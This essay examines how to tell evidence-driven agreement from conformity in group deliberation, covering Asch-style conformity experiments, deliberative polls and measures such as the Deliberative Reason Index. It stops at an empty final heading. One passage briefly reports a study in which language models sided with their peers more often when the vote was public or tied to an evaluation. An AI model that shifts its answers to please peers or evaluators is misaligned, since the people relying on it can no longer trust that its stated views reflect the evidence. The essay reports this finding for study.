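# Telling evidence-driven agreement from conformity when judging a deliberation

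## What can make a group agree

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the arguments and evidence for competing options with an open mind. Governments, researchers and civic groups organise it in many forms, from citizens' juries of a dozen people to random samples of a whole country. Participants often finish closer together than they began. Sometimes the arguments and evidence bring them together, but people also converge for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the question. Counting opinions before and after the discussion is not enough to tell these causes apart.

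Suppose five residents of an apartment block must advise their landlord whether to replace the gas boiler with heat pumps. Before they meet, Ana, Ben and Carla are in favour and Dev and Edith are against. Afterwards all five are in favour, and there are at least four possible explanations for this.

Perhaps an engineer showed the group that the old flue fails a safety rule, which adds a large repair bill to the cost of keeping gas. Dev and Edith had not known this. They checked the figures, asked how the pumps cope in January and changed their minds. This is evidence-driven convergence, in which opinions move closer because participants take in the same facts and arguments and judge them on their merits.

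Or there was no engineer, and Dev and Edith gave way because they heard the sighs each time they objected and wanted to stay on good terms with people they would be sharing a stairwell with for years.

Or a mediator, a person or perhaps an AI system that drafts statements for groups, reworded the proposal to break the deadlock. The new version said the block should have heat pumps "as soon as residents can afford them". Ana and Edith both signed it, though Ana took this to mean next spring and Edith took it to mean never.

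The five may instead have barely influenced one another, and agreed because each had typed the question into the same online cost calculator during the week and got the same favourable figure. This is common-source convergence, agreement among people who never influenced one another but consulted the same source. If the calculator uses an old gas price, all five have made the same mistake.

In every story, the tally goes from 3 against 2 to 5 against 0. If support is coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the group's average rises from 0.6 to 1, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 0.49 to 0. No statistic computed from those ten answers alone can show which story is true. That takes other evidence, such as what Edith thinks privately. The causes also mix in real groups. For example, Dev may have followed the engineer, and Edith may have followed Dev.

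### Yielding to a majority

Much of what psychologists know about conformity starts from an eyesight test described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and, on each of 18 trials, saw two cards, one with a single line and one with three. Each student said aloud, in seating order, which of the three lines matched the single line. The right answer was obvious. All but one of the students were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The one real subject answered after hearing almost everyone else.

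Across 123 subjects, 36.8 percent of the answers on those 12 trials agreed with the majority. By comparison, in Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), 35 of 37 students made no errors when they wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and additional opponents made little difference. One ally who answered correctly cut the errors to a quarter.

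About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists retell their classic studies, argues that the usual account leaves out how many answers stayed independent (about two in three). The criticism is fair, but the effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when they paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

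They also asked five political questions. The confederates all answered yes for some subjects and all answered no for others, and nobody offered an argument either way. The share of subjects saying yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points between the two conditions. For example, 72 percent agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates had said yes, compared with 29 percent when they had said no.

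### Wanting acceptance and wanting to be right

The subjects who yielded did so for different reasons. In interviews with Asch, some said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some had not wanted to spoil his results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard distinguish two kinds of social influence. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations" of another person or group. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Conformity covers both, because in each case a person moves toward a view because others hold it, either to win their acceptance or because their agreement seems to be evidence that the view is true.

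To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard ran the line task on 101 students in several versions, each with 24 trials on which the other judges were wrong. Subjects who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. In another version with partitions and buttons, the experimenters told subjects that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These subjects made 12.47 errors, about twice as many as those who had partitions but no team prize. Seven of the 15 people in the team version mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

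The 5.92 errors made behind partitions are harder to interpret. Deutsch and Gerard attribute them to informational influence, since people judging alone make almost none. But many subjects did not realize that their answers were anonymous, so some of those errors may have come from normative influence.

One more variation bears directly on how to run a meeting. When subjects behind partitions wrote their own answer on paper before seeing the others' answers, their errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. When they wrote it on an erasable pad that only they would ever see, errors fell to 3.90. So a person who has recorded a view first is harder to pull away from it, and more so if others might see the record. (Presumably this also holds for people whose first view was wrong.)

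Researchers have since applied the distinction to AI models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six models a choice with no correct answer. Up to five of them sided with their peers more often when the prompt made the vote public or tied it to a later evaluation.

### What people say and what they believe

Someone who publicly gives in to a group may or may not have changed their mind. In *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation*, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2019) give the standard terms "compliance", for public conformity without private acceptance, and "conversion", for conformity at both levels. The obvious way to tell them apart is to compare what people say in front of the group with what they write alone.

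Asch had 14 subjects who heard the majority speak but wrote down their own answers. Errors fell to 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate. The written answers were still not fully private, because 13 of the subjects assumed the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, applied the idea to a real dispute over whether Penn State University should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Each of 34 students discussed it for 30 to 45 minutes with two to four confederates who argued the opposite side, then filled in an anonymous ballot. Coders judged from video whether the student had also changed position aloud. A third of the students changed both aloud and on the ballot, 10 percent changed only aloud, 10 percent changed only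 on the ballot, and 47 percent changed in neither way. The sample is tiny, and the percentages are slightly inconsistent, since they imply that 43 percent switched on the ballot but the main result is 38 percent. Still, the 10 percent who changed only aloud were complying, and a show of hands would have counted them as persuaded.

The students who changed position on the secret ballot are harder to interpret. They had heard the confederates' arguments and had also been outnumbered by people who all agreed. A secret ballot filters out compliance, but it cannot show whether a sincere change of mind came from the arguments or from the number of people making them.

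### When agreement is evidence

Informational conformity is hard to detect because it is sincere, and hard to condemn because it is often reasonable. Suppose the residents' dispute turns on a fact, whether heat pumps will cost less to run, and suppose each resident judging alone has a 70 percent chance of being right. Start from even odds. If *f* people independently say yes and *a* people independently say no, and each is right with probability *p*, the odds that yes is correct are

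(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*f* − *a*)

Three votes in favour and two against give odds of 7 to 3, or a 70 percent chance, that the pumps are cheaper. Dev and Edith would be sensible to switch based on the vote alone.

If Ana, Ben and Carla all took their view from the same brochure, their three votes carry only as much information as one. The count is then one in favour and two against, which gives odds of 3 to 7. The chance that the pumps are cheaper drops to 30 percent, so Dev and Edith should not have changed their minds.

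The double counting gets worse as people switch. After Dev switches, Edith is outnumbered four to one, and if she treats those four votes as independent judgments, the chance that the majority is right appears to be 93 percent. An outsider who treats the final 5 to 0 vote the same way would put the chance at almost 99 percent, even though nobody has learned anything about heat pumps since the first vote.

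The classroom experiment was an extreme case of this. In the sessions Asch ran, the first confederate read his answers off a small card and the others followed his lead, so all their answers together contained only one piece of information, which was false. Many of those who yielded told Asch they had suspected that the others might be "sheep" following the first speaker, but they went along anyway.

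Deutsch and Gerard point out that even without a group, a measuring or computing machine could have the same influence on someone who had learned to trust it, with hardly any social pressure. The five residents with their cost calculator are in this position. Each may be reasonable to trust it, but together they are no better informed than one of them would be alone. Deutsch and Gerard also warn that unless groups encourage members to express independent judgments, their consensus is likely to be "an empty achievement".

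### How a deliberative poll works

The deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is the best-known attempt to get the benefits of discussion without these distortions. It surveys a random sample of the public, has them deliberate, and surveys them again. Bradburn (1998), in *Polls*, sets out the sequence:

1. A random sample of the population answers a standard attitude questionnaire.
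2. The organisers send participants written briefing materials, which should be accurate and balanced between the competing positions.
3. Participants meet and the organisers divide them at random into small groups. A moderator keeps a light hand on the discussion, and each group works out questions for a panel of experts.
4. In a plenary session the experts, who may include politicians, answer those questions. The groups then meet again to talk over the answers.
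5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire a second time, in confidence. Three to eight weeks may have passed since the first.

The format requires no vote or joint statement, so nobody has to give way for the event to finish. Random groups also bring together people who would not normally meet. Conformity is still possible, because participants complete the last questionnaire while sitting in their groups, which is closer to the written version of the line task than to a polling booth. Participants also told organisers that the most important part of the event was talking with one another, where social pressure could enter, and that the least important was time with the experts.

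### The opinion nobody can observe

Ideally, a judge would compare each person's final opinion with their full-consideration attitude, which is the opinion they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, this opinion best fits the person's own values and interests, and it can differ from one person to another.

Opinions can be placed on a scale from 0 to 1. If *A* is a person's opinion and *A\** is their full-consideration attitude, then 1 − |*A* − *A\**| measures how close the two are. Suppose Edith moves from 0.2 to 0.8 during a discussion. If her full-consideration attitude is 0.7, her score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the discussion has helped her. If it is 0.1, the same move lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.3, because the group has persuaded her to give up an opinion that was close to her full-consideration attitude.

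Nobody can observe *A\**, because nobody has unlimited information or unlimited time to think. Researchers have used statistical models to simulate the opinions of a fully informed public, but the results depend on the models. Every test of a deliberation is therefore indirect. Researchers look for effects that one cause would produce and another would not, such as the pattern that social pressure should produce across many small groups. Convergence alone is weak evidence. People who agreed at the start only because none of them had thought about the question may move apart once they weigh it properly.

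### Agreement without persuasion

Answers can also shift without persuasion or pressure. Taking one survey can change a person's answers to a later one, an effect called panel conditioning. Bradburn notes that answering attitude questions may involve rehearsing and consolidating an opinion. Edith may never have thought about heating until the first questionnaire arrived, and may then have spent a month noticing articles about it. If Dev did the same, both could have changed their minds before the meeting began.

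Regression to the mean comes from noise in people's answers. Bradburn estimates that people take about 15 seconds to answer a question in a typical telephone poll, and those with no settled opinion put one together from whatever comes to mind. Some will give an extreme answer by accident and a milder one next time. In the simplest model, if *m* is the average answer and *r* is the share of the variation in first answers that reflects settled opinion, people who first answered *x* will average *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) on the second survey. On a scale from 0 to 10 with an average of 5 and *r* at 0.6, those who first answered 10 will average 8 on the second survey, and those who first answered 0 will average 2. Both camps seem to have softened, even though no one's settled opinion has changed.

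Regression to the mean alone does not shrink the spread of the whole sample, since other people drift outward by chance as the extreme ones drift in. The spread does shrink if the second round of answers is less noisy than the first, as it might be after a good briefing. If settled opinions have a variance of 6 and noise adds 4, the standard deviation is about 3.2. Reducing the noise variance to 1 lowers the standard deviation to about 2.6, though no settled opinion has moved. The problem is likely to be worst on unfamiliar topics, where first answers are least stable and where Bradburn expects deliberation to change the most answers. Without a comparison group that answered the same two surveys, an organiser who reports how far the firmest opponents moved is including an unknown amount of noise with any real change.

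## Choosing what will count as success

SWEPCO, a Texas electric utility, commissioned a deliberative poll in which about 230 people ranked four ways of meeting the region's demand for power. Before deliberating, 69 percent of those who named a favourite chose new wind and solar plants. Afterwards, 51 percent chose energy conservation and 29 percent chose wind and solar, so the participants agreed less than before. But the share whose rankings fit a single underlying trade-off rose from 41 to 56 percent. Both results come from List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*.

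An organiser who wanted consensus would have to call this event a failure, but one who wanted people to see the choice in the same terms could call it a success. Organisers should choose their criterion before the event, because once they have seen the results they can usually find one that improved. Choosing early also lets them include the necessary questions in the first survey. Some of the measures below need participants to rank the options, and one also needs them to rate dozens of statements.

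### Agreement on a conclusion

The traditional criterion is consensus. If everyone agrees to a decision, nobody has to live under one that someone else imposed. This idea goes back to Rousseau. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes two modern versions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen holds that an outcome is legitimate only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Jürgen Habermas holds that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted discussion.

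Both versions depend on how people come to agree, so the apartment block's 5 to 0 vote would meet neither if Edith gave way because of the sighs. Still, consensus has one clear advantage, which is that the group then knows what to do. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) grant this in *The Ends of Deliberation*, even though they reject consensus as the benchmark.

The main objection to aiming for consensus is that it hides legitimate conflict. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argues that appeals to unity tend to equate the common good with the interests of the powerful, while people with less power are asked to set their concerns aside. Chantal Mouffe thinks some antagonism can never be removed, and calls the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy". Lynn Sanders argues that public discussion itself gives some groups and their preferences an advantage.

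A real case supports part of this. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had to write a referendum question on electoral reform. Toward the end, its members came under pressure to join a consensus, because a united assembly would have more influence on the vote. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, cite this as a way that closeness to power can damage reasoning. Here the goal of agreement was itself a source of conformity. (Training an AI system to maximise participants' ratings of its statements creates a related problem, which a later section covers.)

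Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that the critics need some agreement too. Mouffe wants to challenge differences that involve subordination, and Young wants people to turn private wishes into appeals to justice. Both therefore need a shared standard for deciding which claims deserve respect. I think the reply works, but it supports only agreement on the terms of a dispute, which is much weaker than agreement on the answer.

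Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, answer Sanders with data from their deliberative polls. Social and demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in who changed their mind or in which direction. Large majorities of participants also said that no small clique had dominated the discussion. However, Fishkin and Luskin had not yet tested whether other participants moved toward the views of the more privileged ones.

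### Considered opinions with no verdict

Fishkin and Luskin want to learn what people would think if they knew more about an issue and had thought and talked about it more, and they do not ask participants to agree. A small group has to agree only that a question is worth putting to the experts, and groups usually pick questions whose answers they disagree about. If Edith studies the engineer's figures and ends up more firmly against heat pumps, the event may still have worked well.

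This criterion leaves room for lasting disagreement, but its target is close to the full-consideration attitude, which can't be observed. Fishkin and Luskin therefore rely partly on the quality of the discussion, which should be informed, balanced and civil, and cover all the views that many people hold. Participants should also judge arguments by their merits rather than by who makes them. Fishkin and Luskin also look for indirect signs in participants' answers. For example, participants' values and factual beliefs tend to predict their policy opinions better after deliberation than before.

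### Agreement on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a criterion between consensus and individual opinion, which they call meta-consensus. People reach it when they agree on the nature of the issue, whether or not they agree on what to do. It has three parts:

- **Values.** Edith cares most about her bills and Ana about carbon emissions, but each accepts the other's concern as legitimate.
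- **Beliefs.** They disagree about how heat pumps cope in January, but each finds the other's view credible enough to discuss.
- **Preferences.** They agree on which options are on the table, or on what the options trade off against each other.

Niemeyer and Dryzek looked for meta-consensus in a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors spent four days on the question in 2000. At the start, they took seriously the claims that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and that the road gave remote communities important access. By the end, they had largely rejected both. They worried instead that the road would bring development into the forest, and they had taken account of another route inland.

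So the jury had meta-consensus both before and after deliberating, but about different claims. This limits the value of meta-consensus as a sign of evidence-driven convergence, since a group can agree to take seriously a claim that turns out to be wrong. Niemeyer and Dryzek also had to infer much of it from the jury's discussions and exit interviews, which leaves room for interpretation.

### Measuring whether rankings share a dimension

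One part of meta-consensus is easier to measure. Suppose three residents rank three options: keeping gas, installing a hybrid gas and heat pump system, and switching fully to heat pumps.

- The first prefers gas, then the hybrid, then heat pumps.
- The second prefers the hybrid, then heat pumps, then gas.
- The third prefers heat pumps, then gas, then the hybrid.

Two of the three prefer gas to the hybrid, two prefer the hybrid to heat pumps, and two prefer heat pumps to gas. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. In a voting cycle like this, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

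The options can be placed on a line from gas to hybrid to heat pumps. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the person likes options less the further they are from the favourite in either direction. With three options, the only way to violate this is to rank the middle option last, as the third resident does. No other order would make all the rankings single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice.

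If nobody ranks the hybrid last, there can be no cycle (assuming an odd number of voters and no ties in anyone's ranking). Anyone who prefers gas to the hybrid must then rank gas first. So if gas beats the hybrid, a majority ranks gas first, and gas beats heat pumps as well. The same reasoning applies if heat pumps beat the hybrid. If neither beats it, the hybrid wins.

Real groups rarely fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come:

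*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. The three residents score 2/3, the lowest possible score for three options. For *k* options ranked without ties, the minimum is 2^(*k* − 1) / *k*!, which is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. A score of 0.7 is therefore poor with three options but fairly good with four.

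Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, *S* rose by an average of 0.101, while an index of agreement on first choices fell by an average of 0.046. The biggest gain in *S*, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed how towns should share tax revenue. On three issues that had already received a lot of public attention, such as the future of the British monarchy, *S* barely changed on average. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) used an experiment within the New Haven poll to separate the effect of the discussions at the event from the rest of the process.

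### Measuring whether reasons match preferences

Members of a group can rank options along a shared dimension even when their reasons have little to do with their choices. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), introduced in *Deliberative reason index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022), is meant to measure how closely reasons and choices are connected. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policy options. If reasons and choices are connected, any two participants should agree on the options roughly as much as they agree on the considerations.

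Take Ana and Edith, with only five considerations to keep the sums short. Ana puts running costs first, then warmth, emissions, noise and building work. Edith puts warmth first, then running costs, emissions, building work and noise. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*k*(*k*² − 1))

where *k* is now the number of items. Four considerations differ by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

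They also rank four options. Ana's order is heat pumps, hybrid, new gas boiler, repairing the old boiler. Edith's is new gas boiler, hybrid, heat pumps, repairing the old boiler. Two options differ by two places each, so the squared differences sum to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The gap between the two correlations is 0.6, so Ana and Edith disagree about what to do far more than you would expect from their views of the considerations.

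Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index for a whole group as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

On its own, this pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. A group in which every gap is zero scores 1, even if its members disagree strongly about the policy. Flechtner gives the minimum as −1, although the formula gives lower scores if the average gap exceeds 1.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in 16 of them, with an estimated average gain of 0.113. In one Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys. The Bloomfield Track jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, while its *S* score rose only from 0.75 to 0.83, because one more juror's ranking fitted the line.

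The index depends heavily on the survey. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of considerations and preferences must be complete. If Edith's real worry is that the building work will disturb her sick husband, and no statement mentions this worry, her ranking may look inconsistent when it is not.

The Deliberative Reason Index can also count random answers as consistent, because two correlations that are both near zero differ only slightly. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated groups that answered at random and got average scores of 0.394 for groups of 30 and 0.677 for groups of 100. These exact figures may not apply to the method above, since Veri's simulations correlated considerations with options across respondents instead of comparing pairs of people.

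Veri proposes giving less weight to cases where both correlations are below 0.2. With that correction, the random groups scored 0.132 and −0.094, while results from five Swiss forums changed little. In Winterthur, for example, the uncorrected score rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and the corrected one from 0.22 to 0.52. However, the formula printed in the paper shrinks the gaps, which would raise scores instead of lowering them. Anyone who wants the correction should therefore check how their software applies it. The R package *deliberr* calculates the index and runs permutation tests, which compare a score with scores from shuffled answers.

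Flechtner tested whether good discussion is enough to raise a group's DRI. Groups of five AI agents, running on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, debated topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of quality, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. Flechtner also reports a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 AI models with 526 people who had deliberated. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. Respectful, well-argued discussion is therefore weak evidence that a group's reasons and preferences have become more consistent with each other.

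### What conformity does to each measure

Counting agreement cannot detect conformity, and the confidential questionnaires that Fishkin and Luskin rely on filter out only compliance at best. Meta-consensus is also vulnerable to conformity, since people can accept a concern as legitimate just because everyone around them does.

The effect on *S* depends on what people copy. If everyone adopts the same complete ranking, *S* is 1. But suppose a resident ranks gas first, the hybrid second and heat pumps third, then moves heat pumps to the top to please the others. Gas is now second and the hybrid last, so the ranking no longer fits the line and *S* may fall.

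Participants can also copy a ready-made ranking from a political party. To check for this, List and colleagues split participants by how much they knew at the end. *S* rose by 0.147 on average among the more knowledgeable half and by 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, but it doesn't rule out copying, since well-informed people may also be better at working out which ranking their party favours. The fall in agreement on first choices is better evidence against simple conformity, because a group that was just rallying behind a favourite would have agreed more.

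Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the DRI, because people would converge on preferences without converging on considerations. Whether it does depends on how much they agreed beforehand. The table shows how the score for Ana and Edith changes if Edith copies Ana's ranking of the options, first with the numbers above and then with almost no agreement on the considerations.

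| Situation | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on preferences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar considerations, before | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Edith copies Ana's ranking | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Different considerations, before | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Edith copies Ana's ranking | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The argument holds in the second case but fails in the first, where Edith's conformity looks like better reasoning. Like Ana and Edith in the first case, the Bloomfield Track jurors started out agreeing more on considerations than on preferences, so conformity could have produced some of their large gain. If Edith also copied Ana's views on the considerations, the pair would score a perfect 1. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity on both considerations and preferences would raise the index.

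The best evidence offered against conformity as the explanation comes from pairs who still disagree on both considerations and preferences after deliberating. In the Swedish study, the two kinds of disagreement became more proportionate among these pairs. We would expect conformity to make people agree, so it doesn't easily explain this change. An organiser who uses the index should therefore report these pairs separately, along with the change in each of the two correlations.

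## Measuring opinion change and knowledge gain

Organisers of deliberative polls usually rely on simpler measures than the Deliberative Reason Index. They measure how far people's opinions moved and how much people learned, then check whether those who learned more also changed their opinions more, as they should have if new facts changed their minds.

### From answers to scores

A single survey question is a noisy measure of an opinion, so researchers ask several about each issue. They reverse the scoring where necessary so that a high score always means the same thing (support for heat pumps, for example), average the answers into an index and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Participants also take the same factual quiz before and after deliberating. Ideally, a no-contact control group answers the same surveys at the same times and receives nothing else.

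Net change is the shift in the group's average. Gross change is the average size of the individual shifts, whatever their direction. Suppose the five residents rate the heat pump plan from 0 to 10.

| Resident | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dev | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Edith | 2 | 7 | +5 |

The average is 5 both times, so net change is zero. But four of the five residents changed sides, each moving 5 points, so gross change is (5 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4 points. The spread of opinions is also unchanged, so anyone who saw only the two sets of totals would conclude that the meeting had no effect.

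Noise always adds to gross change. In a large sample, accidental shifts up and down cancel out in the average change, but each one still counts towards gross change. If every answer carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two answers from someone whose opinion has not moved will differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. With the noise variance of 4 from the earlier example, σ is 2, and gross change will be about 2.3 points on a 10-point scale even if nobody has changed their mind. A control group's gross change shows how large this baseline is.

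The last step is a regression that estimates how much further a person's opinion moves for each additional correct quiz answer, holding other influences constant.

### The first deliberative poll

*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll, which brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 for a weekend of discussion about crime. Interviewers had questioned 869 randomly selected voters at home and invited them to attend, offering £50 and a free stay in a good hotel. Those who came were much like those who stayed away, except that they knew somewhat more about law and politics. They spent five and a half hours in small groups and another five putting questions to experts and politicians.

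The questionnaire had 52 items on crime. Most were proposals that people rated from 1 to 5, and three were beliefs, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the 52 items. The table gives a few examples.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
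| Just warn first-time child burglars | 3.24 | 3.60 | 63% |
| Protect the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |
| Allow the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |

Participants became less supportive of prison and more protective of defendants' rights, but large majorities still wanted the death penalty restored. The last two rows show gross change without net change. On the death penalty, 21 percent of participants moved into, out of or across the neutral position, and 8 percent switched sides, but the average barely moved. It is unclear how much of this was a change of mind, because Manchester had no control group.

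The quiz had eight true-or-false statements, half about the legal system and half about politics in general. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent. The share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. The share who knew that magistrates' courts do not hold jury trials rose by ten percentage points. But slightly fewer knew that British courts could no longer sentence murderers to death, and scores on general politics did not improve. Without a badly worded item about the electoral register, the average score rose from 52 to 62 percent.

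Participants' opinions did not converge as they learned. The standard deviation rose on four of the five indices that combined most of the questions. On punishment, for example, the event as a whole moved opinion towards leniency, with the average falling from 0.597 to 0.537, but the standard deviation rose from 0.157 to 0.180. Manchester is therefore useful for studying why opinions change, but it is a weak example of convergence.

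### Learning against group influence

To find out why opinions had moved, Luskin and colleagues used two measures to explain each participant's change on an index. These were the participant's quiz score at the end and the distance between their starting position and the average starting position of the others in their small group. If learning had changed people's opinions, those with high scores should have moved further in the direction of the overall shift. If people had followed their groups, those who started furthest from the others should have moved furthest towards them.

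They found both patterns. On four of the five indices, participants who got all seven remaining quiz questions right moved further than those who got none right, by 7 to 10 percent of the scale. The exception was the index on social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools. Distance from the group seemed to matter even more, and did so on all five indices.

However, much of the apparent group effect comes from regression to the mean, because people whose first answers were extreme by chance also tend to start far from their group. The researchers therefore included the person's own starting position and the group's average as separate predictors. The group's average had a significant effect on only two indices, punishment and defendants' rights. Moving a participant from the group with the lowest starting average to the one with the highest would have shifted their opinion by about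 4 percent of the scale, on average across the five indices.

The authors conclude that opinion change depended modestly on small groups and rather more on learning. Their comparison exaggerates the relative effect of learning, because they used the range of averages that occurred for the groups but compared a perfect score with zero for the quiz. Two participants with a more ordinary difference in scores, such as three and six correct answers, would differ in opinion change by about 3 or 4 percent of the scale, no more than the group effect.

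They also looked at whether groups became more extreme or more uniform. With 20 groups and five indices there were 100 cases to check. The group's average moved further from the overall starting average in 51 of them, and opinions within the group became less spread out in 53. Strong pressure to conform should have narrowed the spread in far more than half. (A later section returns to this test with data from 21 deliberative polls.)

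### Five explanations for one result

In 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change through interpreters. This time there was a control group of 729. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared the two groups' April answers with their August answers, given more than two months after the event.

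Participants' average score on a 10-point index of favourable attitudes to immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the control group's went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants' support for putting climate action ahead of economic growth rose from 5.87 to 6.32, but the control group's also rose, from 5.56 to 5.80, so more than half of the participants' shift might have happened without the event. A regression that also adjusts for people's initial views and background gives a larger effect than this simple comparison, 0.37 points. Participants also came to think better of the European Union, which was not on the agenda.

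Sanders then tested five possible explanations:

- **Self-selection.** People willing to give up a weekend to talk about politics may be unusually ready to change their minds. Reweighting the participants to match the control group on gender, education and interest in politics made little difference to the results.
- **Knowledge.** Scores on a six-question quiz rose among participants, but people whose scores rose more did not change their attitudes more.
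- **Discussion quality.** Opinions did not move further in the groups whose members rated their discussions highly.
- **Small-group pressure.** People who began above or below their group's average showed no consistent tendency to move towards it.
- **Clarifying arguments.** Participants rated how useful they had found the experts, politicians, briefing materials and informal conversations. These ratings rarely predicted who changed.

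Sanders estimated effects for the last four explanations across eight attitudes. Only four of these effects were statistically significant, roughly what chance alone would produce, and one of those pointed in the wrong direction. The knowledge explanation still failed when Sanders used final quiz scores, as the Manchester study had, instead of gains, or allowed the effect of knowledge to depend on other factors such as discussion quality.

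Knowledge may have mattered in a way that this kind of test cannot detect. The political scientist John Zaller found that learning can strengthen the attitudes people already hold. If learning made supporters of immigration more supportive and opponents more opposed, the two effects would cancel out and learning would seem to have no effect. Sanders thinks the results fit this account.

Sanders also suggests that the organisers may have influenced people. Deliberative polls tend to be run by liberal-minded academics, whose outlook could pervade an event even if they try hard to be neutral. Participants who picked up on it would all feel the same pressure, so comparing small groups with each other would not reveal it. Sanders proposes testing this by running otherwise identical events in different styles.

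### What people believed beforehand

In *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, Smets and Isernia used the same poll to compare three models of how people form political attitudes. In the first, people who follow politics take cues from parties and the media about what to think. In the second, they judge new information in light of their predispositions, such as general hostility to immigrants or a sense of being European. In the third, attitudes depend mainly on facts and balanced arguments, so participants should change their views because of what they learn.

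Among both participants and the control group, predispositions predicted attitudes far better than knowledge, which had only a negligible effect. Deliberation changed how closely attitudes followed predispositions. Attitudes on immigration followed predispositions more closely afterwards, while participants' views on the EU became more nuanced.

This is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Smets and Isernia measured hostility to immigrants partly by asking whether immigration increases crime, then used that measure to predict whether people saw immigrants as a cultural or economic threat. Answers to such similar questions are bound to correlate, whatever people have learned.

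Both studies also depend on the same difficult quiz. For one question, participants had to pick which of four statements about the EU's Blue Card for foreign workers was true. Participants averaged 1.18 correct answers out of 6 before the event, 2.19 at the end of it and 2.12 in August, while the control group's average went from 1.05 to 1.03. Guessing every answer would average 1.5 (some averages are lower because "don't know" counted as wrong). The event clearly taught participants something, but most of their answers were still wrong, so the quiz was a poor guide to how much each person had learned.

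### When opposing parties move

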